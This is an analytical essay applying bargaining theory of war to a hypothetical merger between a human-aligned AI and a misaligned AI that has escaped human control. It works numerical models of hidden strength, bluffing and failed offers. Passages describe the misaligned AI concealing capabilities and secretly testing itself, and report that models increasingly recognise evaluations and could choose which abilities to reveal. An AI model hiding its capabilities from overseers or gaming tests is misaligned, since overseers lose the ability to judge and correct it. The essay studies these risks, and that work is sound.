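# Private information and bluffing about strength in mergers between human-aligned and misaligned AI systems

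## What a merger is and why both sides should prefer it to a fight

A merger between advanced AI systems is an arrangement in which two systems with different goals hand all their resources to a single successor, which serves both sets of goals in agreed proportions. Writers on AI have proposed it as a way for powerful systems to settle a conflict without fighting. Such a conflict could arise between an aligned system, which pursues goals humans endorse, and a misaligned one, whose goals conflict with those. Below, A refers to the aligned system together with the people it answers to, and M refers to the misaligned system.

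The proportions depend on who would win if the two fought. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other cannot see, and may hope to get better terms by misrepresenting it. Political scientists have studied this kind of bargaining between states for decades. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight when fighting is wasteful, and his answer has shaped most later work. Little has appeared on the same problem in AI mergers. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the theory to war between AI and humanity, and expects failures of information to be especially likely there. Applying Fearon's results to A and M is an extrapolation, but a fairly direct one, because the model needs only two parties, something to divide and a wasteful way of fighting over it.

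### How two systems become one

The idea of an AI merger dates from at least 2008. The mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they will miss some good deals because one company knows something the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers do not fully share its owners' interests.

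Dai argued that two AIs could escape the agency costs because they would build the merged entity themselves. Each would check during construction that the new system will pursue the agreed combination of goals. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and after the check neither side would have anything left to supervise. Dai also suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained.

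A merger still leaves the two sides with unequal knowledge. Trading partners have this problem too, but they can adjust their terms from one deal to the next as they learn. Merging AIs settle their shares only once, and they have already handed over everything by the time they discover a mistake.

Dai's successor maximises a weighted average of two utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the system prefers. With U_A for A's function and U_M for M's, the successor maximises

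U = (1 − w) × U_A + w × U_M

where w, between 0 and 1, is M's merger weight. Utilities have no natural unit, so the two sides must also agree on a scale, for instance 0 for the worst outcome at issue and 1 for the best. Otherwise either side could multiply its own numbers by ten and swamp the other.

If both sides want the same divisible resource, such as energy or raw material, raising w never reduces the amount that goes to M's goals. We can therefore describe a merger by x, the share of a stake of size 1 that M's goals receive, and treat weight and share as the same number.

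The weight and the share coincide exactly only in special cases. If each side's utility grows with the logarithm of its share, so that every doubling is worth the same, a successor with weight w gives M's goals the share w. If utility instead rises in proportion to the share, the successor gives everything to the side with the larger weight, and the two parties would have to write the division into the agreement or settle it by lottery.

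The simplification fits even less well when goals can't be partly achieved. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, each satisfied only if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its product. An even split would satisfy neither. A successor that adds up the two utilities would pursue whichever goal had even a slightly better chance of success, and the AI with the worse chance would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both could accept a nearly even chance of getting their goal. But a system that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin flip between two outcomes to the better of the two, so the successor would have no reason to flip the coin itself.

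The two sides can avoid this problem by drawing lots before they build the successor. The draw selects the weights, and the successor then maximises an ordinary weighted sum. For goals of this kind, M's share x is the probability that M wins the draw.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states must divide something, such as territory, represented as the interval from 0 to 1. They can agree on a division or go to war, in which case the winner takes all of it and both bear a cost. Fearon wrote p for the chance that the state called A wins. Because M's hidden strength is the main concern here, we instead use p for the probability that M would win a fight against A, and call this M's strength. Let c_M and c_A be each side's cost of fighting, win or lose, as a fraction of the stake.

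If M fights, it wins the whole stake with probability p and loses c_M whether or not it wins, so its conflict payoff is p − c_M. A wins with probability 1 − p, so its conflict payoff is 1 − p − c_A. Neither side will accept a deal that gives it less than its conflict payoff.

Now consider a merger in which M's goals receive x and A's goals receive 1 − x. M prefers it to fighting if

x > p − c_M

and A prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − c_A, which rearranges to

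x < p + c_A.

Both sides do better with any share between p − c_M and p + c_A than with a fight. The width of this bargaining range is c_M + c_A, the total that fighting would destroy. As long as fighting destroys anything, the range includes x = p, which gives each side what it would win on average in a fight, without the losses. If the goals can't be divided, a lottery with the same odds as the fight has the same effect. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars with one another by allocating construction contracts by lot.

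In Fearon's own illustration, two people can split $100 if they agree on how, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, minus the $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The model's cost terms measure a side's losses from fighting relative to what it would gain by winning, so the same physical damage counts for less when the prize is larger. If M and A were fighting for control of the whole future, the losses from even a very destructive fight might be only a small fraction of the stake. The bargaining range would then be narrow, and a modest error about p could put an offer outside it.

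The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that M would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that neither prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. The third is that the stake can be divided. The paperclip and staple systems violate the last two, because half the universe is worth nothing to them, while an even chance of all of it is worth a good deal. Drawing lots solves both problems, because each system values a chance of success in proportion to its probability.

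Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker. This is a stronger assumption for A than for a state, because A consists of an AI system and the people it answers to. If whoever chose to fight could leave others to bear the losses, A might reject a merger that was good for A as a whole. Fearon recognised that this can happen in states but set it aside as a different kind of explanation for war.

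### A numerical example

Suppose M is one of two types, where a type is a possible state of its private information. A weak M would win a fight with probability 0.3 and a strong M with probability 0.6. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. M knows its type, but A does not and assigns probability q to M being strong. The numbers are illustrative.

| | M is weak | M is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that M would win (p) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
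| M's conflict payoff | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A's conflict payoff | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bargaining range for M's share | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

If A knew M's type, a deal would be easy to find. A fight destroys 0.2 of the stake whether M is weak or strong, and a merger saves that amount for the two sides to split. Giving a weak M a share of 0.3, or a strong M a share of 0.6, leaves each side with 0.1 more than it would get from fighting.

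The two ranges do not overlap. A would concede at most 0.4 to an M it knew to be weak, and a strong M will take no less than 0.5. No single share is therefore both acceptable to a strong M and better for A than fighting a weak one. If A offers 0.3, a strong M refuses. If A offers 0.6 and M is weak, A gives up more than it would have lost, on average, by fighting.

The gap appears because the difference in strength between the types, 0.3, exceeds the two sides' combined loss from fighting, 0.2. If each side instead lost 0.2 by fighting, the ranges would run from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.8, and both sides would accept a share of 0.45 whatever M's type. Hidden strength is therefore the greatest obstacle to a merger when the types differ greatly in strength and both sides would lose little by fighting.

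### Why rational parties might still fight

Under these assumptions, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting always exists, so it is odd that rational parties ever fight. Fearon called this the central puzzle about war and found that most of the usual explanations do not solve it. One is that no higher authority prevents states from using force, which is true but does not explain why they would choose war over a less destructive option. Another is that both sides expect to gain from war, but even when they do, some division would give both of them more.

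Disagreement about who would win looks like a more promising explanation for fighting. If both people in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. But Fearon asked how rational parties could disagree so much. He uses a standard definition of rationality, taken from the economist John Harsanyi, under which two rational agents with the same information reach the same probabilities. Any disagreement must then come from private information, meaning something that only one side knows.

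AI systems might not meet that standard. In a second example, Dai described two AIs that find a locked safe. Each is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started from different assumptions about the world. The contents are worth 3 units to each AI, and one attempt costs a dollar that would otherwise buy 2 units. Alone, each AI would try its guess and expect 2.7 units. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 units from an attempt and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge, even though neither is hiding anything. Two systems built by different methods could disagree in this way about the outcome of a fight, and exchanging evidence might not resolve the disagreement.

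Fearon's first explanation for why rational parties fight combines private information with an incentive to misrepresent it. Both sides lose by fighting, so both would gain if they could pool what they know, agree on p and divide the stake accordingly. But each also wants a larger share, which gives it a reason to misrepresent its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the quality of its own army. Russia believed that Japan would not dare to attack, so it made no real compromise in the proposals the two governments exchanged in 1903. Fearon points out that it would have changed little if Japan had announced that its army was better than it looked, because the Russians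 had no reason to believe it.

Fearon's second explanation is that the parties cannot commit to keeping a deal. Both may prefer the deal to war and still fail to reach it, because one of them would have an incentive to break it later. A possible third explanation is that the stakes cannot be divided, but Fearon found this less convincing because parties can usually add side payments or draw lots.

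Commitment problems could also trouble a merger. M might stop halfway through handing over its resources and attack A, which might already have handed over most of its own. Dai's proposal that both sides verify the successor as they build it addresses the successor's goals but not the transfer, and two systems that hold all the power between them have no third party to supervise it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on states racing to build superintelligence, puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information as a cause of war. Goldstein expects both to be serious between AI and humanity. But the two problems are separable. Even if A and M can build a successor they both trust and complete the transfer safely, they still have to agree on a share, and M knows its type while A does not.

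People interested in AI mergers have disagreed about whether this remaining problem is real. In an online discussion that began in June 2017, one participant argued that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips, would merge immediately if both reasoned correctly. The participant's reasoning was that an arms race or a war would waste resources both could use, and that sufficiently rational agents always achieve a common interest. The two AIs would agree on how a war would probably go and divide things in that proportion. Another participant replied with Fearon's two mechanisms. This participant allowed that superintelligent systems could perhaps bind themselves to agreements, but argued that when war is a real possibility, each side has an incentive to exaggerate its power or resolve to get better terms. The first participant granted that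 such bargaining would probably involve deception, and suggested remedies that included precommitments to reward proof of a hidden advantage and simulated wars with binding results.

The numerical example supports the reply. A and M both gain from saving the 0.2 that a fight would destroy, but a weak M also gains from being taken for a strong one. M's smallest share in the strong range is 0.5, and its largest in the weak range is 0.4. If A believes a weak M's false claim of strength and makes an offer in the strong range, M gets at least 0.5, which is more than A would knowingly offer a weak M.

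## What counts as strength, and who can see it

A weak M can pass for a strong one only because A cannot tell them apart. But the sides might also be unsure about a fight for reasons other than concealment, and those reasons affect a merger differently. M could in principle show A a fact it is hiding, but it has nothing to show if neither side knows the fact or if both know it and interpret it differently.

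### Private information and what resembles it

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) describes what a party knows by listing the possible states of the world and grouping those the party cannot tell apart. In the numerical example, M can tell whether it is weak or strong, and A cannot. M has private information about strength, then, whenever it can distinguish between states that differ in p and A cannot. Facts that everyone knows may affect p just as much. Fey and Ramsay point out that everyone in the Second World War knew Britain was an island, but Germany knew things about the capabilities and tactics of its own units that its enemies did not.

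Ignorance that both sides share need not prevent a merger. Suppose the outcome of a fight would depend on a kind of attack on power grids that neither side has tried, and neither knows whether it would work. This makes p very uncertain, but equally so for both. In the numerical example, suppose the two types are as far apart as before, but M does not know its own type either and both sides think the two types equally likely. Neither side could then act on the difference between the types. Both would put p at 0.45, the bargaining range would run from 0.35 to 0.55, and they could merge at 0.45.

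Two sides with the same evidence can also reach different conclusions because they started from different beliefs, as the AIs in Dai's locked-safe example did. For example, M and A might study the same public record of cyberattacks. If training has led M to expect attackers to win and A to expect defenders to hold out, M might put p at 0.6 and A might put it at 0.3. The bargaining ranges for those two values do not overlap, so the merger fails as it would if M were hiding its strength, even though M has no private information to reveal.

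Political scientists use the term mutual optimism when two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, so at least one estimate must be too high. This can happen even when one side expects to lose, as with estimates of 0.4 and 0.8. Different starting beliefs or private information can produce mutual optimism.

M may also know more than A about M's cost of conflict, or about M's resolve, meaning its willingness to bear that cost. An M whose goals lie in the distant future might care little about a decade of destruction, and A might not realise this. Slantchev and Tarar note in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that Fearon's analysis dealt with hidden costs rather than hidden military capabilities.

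Hidden costs do less damage to a merger than hidden strength does. Suppose both sides know that p is 0.6, but only M knows whether fighting would cost it 0.1 or 0.3. M's conflict payoff is then 0.5 or 0.3, while A's is 0.3 in both cases. A would therefore concede up to 0.7 to either type of M, and any share for M between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than fighting for A and for both types. A might still gamble on a lower offer. When M's strength is hidden, A does not know its own conflict payoff either, and there may be no share that A and both types of M prefer to fighting.

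### Whether both sides can stay optimistic

Suppose M is strong and q is 0.2, so A thinks M is probably weak. Averaging over the two types, A puts p at 0.36 and expects 0.54 from a fight. M expects 0.5. Together they expect more than the whole stake, so no division would give both as much as they expect from fighting. But if A sees that M is ready to fight, that is evidence that M is strong, because a weak M would have less reason to fight. Political scientists disagree about whether rational parties can both remain optimistic once they draw such inferences.

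Fey and Ramsay argue that they cannot. In their illustration, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who rolled higher, at a small cost to each, but only if both agree. Suppose each is at first willing to bet with a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob agrees to bet, he has at least a 4, so Alice can at best tie with a 4 and should bet only with a 5 or 6. The same reasoning applies to Bob. But then a 5 can at best tie, so each should bet only with a 6. Two sixes would also tie, and both would still pay the cost of betting, so they never bet.

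The general result comes from adding up what the two sides expect. Let W be the set of states in which A and M fight. Let P be M's average chance of winning across those states, and X the average share that a settlement would have given it. If both sides choose to fight in W, then

P − c_M ≥ X

and

(1 − P) − c_A ≥ 1 − X.

Adding the two inequalities gives −(c_M + c_A) ≥ 0, which is impossible if fighting costs anything. The proof assumes that both sides start from the same beliefs and that each knows when a fight is about to happen. It also assumes that either side can prevent a fight by choosing a settlement whose terms do not depend on how the sides have behaved. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some imperfect reasoners, including parties that ignore bad news.

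Slantchev and Tarar object that a side in a real crisis can't stop a fight on its own in this way. In one of their examples, each of two states expects 1/4 from war, and the settlement would give 4/5 to one and 1/5 to the other. The state getting 1/5 would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its opponent can impose the settlement anyway. A merger on such terms would give M less than it expects from fighting, and A can't force M to hand over its resources.

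In the model that Slantchev and Tarar defend, A offers M a share, and M either accepts it or fights. If A is confident enough that M is weak, A rationally offers less than a strong M would take, so a strong M fights. War therefore occurs exactly when both are optimistic, that is, when A is confident enough that M is weak and M knows it is strong.

Fey and Ramsay object that in models of this kind, M reveals its strength by refusing the offer. By the time the fighting starts, A is no longer optimistic and would rather improve its offer, but the model doesn't allow it to. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with more than two types, a refusal may show only that M is not the weakest. In their example, the informed side would win with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. After one refusal, the other side could still rationally make a second offer that the strongest type would turn down. They also show that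 if A could always reopen talks, and M could not attack in the meantime, A would never need to concede anything. A weak M might also refuse in order to look strong, which makes a refusal less informative than Bob's willingness to bet.

Slantchev and Tarar's model is closer to the case of a merger, because either AI could attack without the other's consent. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, later argued that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether to call the cause optimism. Fey and Ramsay had said from the start that they did not dismiss private information as part of the explanation for war. Better reasoning would therefore not be enough to save a merger, because A could draw every inference correctly and still lose the deal by making an offer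 that was a sensible risk at the time.

### What an AI's strength consists of

At least five things would affect M's chance of winning, and A could observe some of them much better than others. The entries below are inferences from how AI systems run today.

| Part of M's strength | What A could observe | What M would know |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large data centres, chip purchases and electricity use, but perhaps not machines that M has hijacked or rented under another name | How much it controls |
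| Running copies | Copies on hardware that A or its allies operate | How many there are, unless some have lost contact |
| Unreleased capabilities | Only what M has done in public or in outside tests | The results of its own tests, though perhaps not everything it could do |
| Knowledge of A's weak points | Nothing, unless A finds the same flaw | The flaw, though not whether A has since repaired it |
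| Allies | Open alliances and the resources of known allies | Secret promises, though not whether the allies will keep them |

Computing power is the hardest kind of strength to hide, because the hardware takes up space and uses electricity. Each copy of an AI needs hardware to run on, so if A can estimate how much hardware M has, it can also estimate the maximum number of copies M can run, even without seeing any of them.

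It is harder to see what M can do with its hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies already have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and run their models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. Two systems with the same visible hardware could therefore differ a great deal in strength.

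Knowledge of weak points is unusual because it concerns the other side's strength. If M has found a flaw in A's defences that A does not know about, A will overestimate its own chances however carefully it studies M. If M has allies, it knows what they have promised, but they may not have decided themselves whether they would fight.

A has its own version of every item in the table, and M would be uncertain about some of them. The numerical example leaves this out.

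### Why humans and AIs might disagree about who would win

Goldstein gives seven reasons why AI strength would be unusually hard to estimate. But a fact that is hard for everyone to estimate gives neither side an advantage, so for each reason we need to ask whether M would know more than A.

Three of the reasons concern novelty. AIs and humanity have never fought a war, whereas human adversaries have often fought each other before. The fighting might be over information and control of the internet, with methods that have no track record. The two sides would also differ physically, so biological and chemical weapons, for instance, might not harm an AI. All three reasons would leave both sides uncertain, and M would gain private information only if it could rehearse, for example by practising attacks on simulated copies of A's systems. Physical difference also matters less here than in Goldstein's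 case because A includes an AI, although the people A answers to remain vulnerable to weapons that cannot harm M.

Goldstein also points out that AIs make decisions much faster than people do, possibly within nanoseconds, and that nobody knows how this would affect the outcome. Both sides share this uncertainty too. But A's speed depends heavily on whether its AI must wait for human approval before acting. A knows its own approval rules and M may not, so A could have private information about its speed.

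Another of Goldstein's reasons is that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a poor guide to strength. There is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a probability of winning a war. This difficulty also affects both sides, but it affects A more. A has only M's scores on the tests outsiders have managed to run, while M can test itself as often as it likes on tasks that resemble the fight it expects.

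AI systems are also hard to interpret. Their strategies emerge from training rather than being written by developers, and people have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. Of the seven reasons, this one points most clearly to private information, provided that M understands itself better than others do. Goldstein seems to expect that it would, since the paper is about AIs with situational awareness, which includes knowing their own capabilities.

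The remaining reason is that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained or tested in. A war would be such a situation, and M might be as surprised by its own behaviour as A would be.

Most of the seven reasons, then, create the same difficulty for both sides. Goldstein anticipates this objection and allows that the two sides might find victory hard to predict in the same way and so agree on the odds. Goldstein answers that three further things would still make their estimates differ. One is the incentive to bluff, which may have more effect when uncertainty is already high. Another is that humans and AIs may analyse data with very different tools and so make different predictions from the same evidence. That is closer to disagreement from different starting beliefs than to private information, and disclosure might not resolve it. It may also matter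 less in a merger than in a war between AIs and humanity, because A's own AI might analyse evidence much as M does.

Goldstein's third claim is that humans would be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever become agents, and when such agents appear, many may assume they will always be obedient. Decision-makers who think this way would not see M as a party to bargain with, and would in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. In the numerical example, they would expect 0.9 from a fight and concede at most 0.1. Even a weak M would refuse that, because it expects 0.2 from fighting. This overconfidence would therefore block mergers with weak and strong M alike, whereas if M's strength is only hidden, A is still willing to make an offer that at least a weak M would accept.

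There is some evidence that even well-informed people underestimate AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. One of its main measures is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Underestimating how fast AI will improve is a much milder mistake than assuming that AIs will always obey, and Cotra corrected it quickly. The overconfidence Goldstein describes would be a serious obstacle only if it persisted despite such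 evidence.

### When one side answers to humans

Because A answers to people, more may be publicly known about its strength than about M's. Developers publish test results for the models they release, and outside groups publish more. M could read these results, while an M that has escaped human control would publish nothing about itself. A might have test results from before M escaped, but they would become less useful as M acquired hardware or improved. This is a reason to treat M's strength as the main unknown, as the numerical example does.

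The public record is incomplete, though, and developers have reasons to keep it so. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

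METR later did its own investigation with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. A rival reading the published version would learn roughly how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but not enough to check the estimate, so the redacted evidence is private information in the strict sense.

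The people in charge of A may not know its full strength either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on the investigation and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. Even so, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

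METR and Anthropic also disagreed over evidence that both had seen. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a review of an earlier report, from February, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Part of the company's case was a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too loosely framed to show much about the overall risk.

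A's AI might know things about its own abilities that its overseers do not, and testing may not close this gap. In work published in METR's *Notes*, three researchers had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that the setting looked fake. A system that recognises a test can choose which abilities to reveal. Fearon's assumption that each side is a single decision-maker would then fail for A, because its AI would have private information that its overseers lacked.

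The overseers' dependence on A becomes more serious when M makes claims about its strength. Suppose M says it has found a way through A's defences. The overseers may be unable to judge quickly enough, or at all, whether this is plausible, and would have to ask A's AI. If the AI is mistaken, they might reject a merger they should accept or concede far too much, and they would have no independent way to discover the mistake.

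Current AI systems are weakest at the kind of judgement needed to work out whether a rival could win a war. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging a rival's strength resembles these tasks more than programming, where a computer can check the answer. Any AI strong enough to negotiate a merger would presumably be better at both kinds of task, but its overseers would still find it easier to trust answers that someone could check.

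### How well anyone can measure capability

Public measurement of AI is improving, but so are the systems being measured. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests contained too few tasks that long. Cotra noted that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for one model's time horizon had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

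The results depend partly on judgment calls. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR 2026). In the Anthropic investigation, METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny, other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The research group Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress but could not determine a precise rate.

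Both sides share most of this uncertainty, and shared uncertainty alone would not prevent a merger. The problem arises when M can measure its own strength better than anyone else can. M could run thousands of private trials on the tasks that matter to it, while A would have only a wide range of estimates from public tests. M's private information would be whatever its trials had shown about where its strength falls in that range.

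A would not need to learn M's strength exactly. In the numerical example, the bargaining ranges for any two types overlap if their chances of winning differ by less than 0.2, the total loss from fighting. If evidence placed p between 0.45 and 0.6, A and every remaining type of M would prefer any share between 0.5 and 0.55 to fighting. But the evidence would have to be about p itself, and METR's measurements are in hours of human work and rates of improvement. Nobody has a tested method for converting those into a probability of winning a fight.

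## How uncertainty about strength leads to offers that fail

Even if A can't find out how strong M is, it still has to decide what share to offer. In the simplest model of that decision, which Slantchev and Tarar defend, A makes a single offer and M either accepts it or fights. Real negotiators also make counteroffers, but Fey and Kenkel (2019) showed in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that the model can still represent longer negotiations in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Every equilibrium outcome of a longer negotiation has the same risk of war, and the same division of benefits, as some take-it-or-leave-it offer.

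### The risk–reward trade-off

In the numerical example, A has only two offers worth considering. The lowest offer a weak M accepts is 0.2, its conflict payoff, and the lowest a strong M accepts is 0.5, assuming that M accepts when it is indifferent. A strong M would still refuse an offer between the two, which would also give a weak M more than it needs. An offer above 0.5 gives both types more than they need.

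| A's offer to M | If M is weak | If M is strong | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | M accepts, A gets 0.5 | M accepts, A gets 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | M accepts, A gets 0.8 | M fights, A gets 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5q |

The last entry is 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, which exceeds 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. A therefore does better with the low offer unless it is at least 60 percent sure that M is strong. If q is 0.5, the low offer is worth 0.55 to A, even though it leads to a fight half the time.

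When A gambles, the probability of conflict is q, so the risk rises as A considers a strong M more likely. When q reaches 0.6, A switches to the safe offer and the risk disappears.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let D be the gap between the strong and weak types' chances of winning, and let C be the two sides' total cost of conflict. Compared with the safe offer, a low offer gains A an extra D if M is weak. If M is strong, the low offer costs A exactly C, because the safe offer would have left A with everything that the fight destroys. A therefore gambles when (1 − q) × D is greater than q × C, which rearranges to

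q < D / (D + C).

| | D | C | A gambles when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical example | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Strong M wins with probability 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Each side loses 0.2 by fighting | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

A wider gap gives A more reason to gamble, because A must concede more to make the safe offer, which both types accept. If q is 0.65, A makes the safe offer in the original example but gambles when a strong M would win with probability 0.8. Larger losses from fighting give A more reason to play safe. If q is 0.5, A gambles in the original example but makes the safe offer when each side would lose 0.2 by fighting.

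In that high-cost case, A gambles on a lower offer when q is below 0.43, even though a share of 0.45 would suit everyone, because a weak M would accept much less. A merger can therefore fail even when such a share exists, if one side can try for better terms.

The rule is discouraging for a merger between powerful AI systems. D could be large if AI capabilities are as hard to measure as Goldstein argues, and C could be small if the stake is control of the whole future. If D were 0.3 and C were 0.02, A would gamble unless it was about 94 percent sure that M was strong.

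### Why it is the strong type that fights

In this model, a weak M always accepts the offer and only a strong M refuses, so a bluffer never causes the fight. The strong M may have truthfully told A beforehand that it was strong, but A did not believe it because a weak M would have made the same claim.

Something similar happened on 21 July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. As Fearon recounts, such warnings had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to make them whether or not it would fight. On 18 July the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans' doubts were more about Russia's willingness to fight than about its strength, but they discounted a true warning for the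 same reason that A would.

Since only a strong M fights, A fights when its chances are worst. With q at 0.5, A's overall chance of beating M is 0.55, but its chance in the fights that happen is only 0.4. If A used its overall chance to judge how much it would lose from a refusal, it would gamble whenever q was below about 0.72, instead of only when q was below 0.6.

In this model, A's gamble doesn't hurt a strong M, which expects 0.5 from fighting and would have received 0.5 from the safe offer. A bears the whole loss, ending up with 0.3 instead of 0.5, because only A makes an offer and so A keeps everything saved by avoiding a fight. If the two sides would instead have split that saving evenly once A knew M's type, a strong M would have received 0.6, and it would get 0.1 less when A didn't believe it was strong.

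### Many possible strengths

M's strength could lie anywhere in a range, so A has to choose the strongest M that its offer would satisfy. Fearon studied a version of this choice in which the hidden information is how much the rival would lose by fighting. He found that, under broad conditions, the best demand carries some risk of war if the side making it would lose little by fighting.

Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, use a similar model that also covers hidden strength. Suppose A considers raising its offer x slightly. The increase wins over the types of M that were just about to refuse, and each fight avoided saves A the full cost C. But A must also pay the increase to every weaker type, which would have accepted anyway. A's best offer balances the two:

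C × g(x) = G(x)

Here G(x) is the probability that M would accept x, and g(x) measures how many types are close to refusing it. If few are, raising the offer prevents few fights, so A stops early.

Suppose M's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, so that its conflict payoff lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Under the formula, A offers 0.4, which is the weakest type's conflict payoff plus C. M refuses if its chance of winning is above 0.5, so the probability of conflict is one third.

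More generally, if every strength in a range of width D is equally likely, the probability of conflict is 1 − C/D, or zero if C is at least as large as D. Extending the range to 0.8 raises the probability to 60 percent. Doubling each side's cost, with the original range, removes the risk. With only two types, some risk remained at that higher cost because A had to raise its offer from 0.1 to 0.4 to win over the other type, whereas here even a small increase wins over some types.

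Some historical evidence links a wider range to more fighting. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's finding that as gunpowder artillery spread through Europe in the fifteenth century, early uncertainty about how well cannons worked increased conflict. Later battles showed what cannons could do, and conflict declined as states' beliefs converged.

### When M must choose whether to learn its own strength

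The analysis so far assumes that M knows its own strength. But an AI that has never fought might have to test itself to find out, and it could choose not to.

In the two-type example with q at 0.5, suppose that M doesn't know which type it is. M expects 0.35 from a fight, so A offers 0.35, M accepts and A keeps 0.65. Now suppose M can secretly test itself before the offer arrives. If M learns that it is weak, it accepts as before. If it learns that it is strong, it refuses and expects 0.5 from fighting. The test is therefore worth 0.075 to M, half of the 0.15 it gains when strong. If A doesn't suspect a test, A loses 0.175 on average, because half the time its offer now leads to a fight.

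Gibilisco and colleagues give Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises as an example of a state making this kind of choice. The exercises served partly to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. In the paper's model, neither side initially knows how strong the receiver of the offer is. The receiver can spend resources to find out, but the proposer can't see whether it did or what it learned.

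A's best offer to an untested M also gives M the strongest reason to test its own strength, because the offer leaves M undecided between accepting and fighting. New information is most likely to change M's decision at that point. If A expects M to have tested itself, A adjusts its offer, and the test becomes less valuable.

The table applies their formulas to an M whose chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Fighting still takes 0.1 from each side. The cost of the test is a fraction of the stake.

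| Cost of the test to M | Chance that M tests itself | A's offer | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.017 | 100% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 0.37 | 40% |
| Just under 0.0375 | 86% | 0.35 | 43% |
| Above 0.0375 | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |

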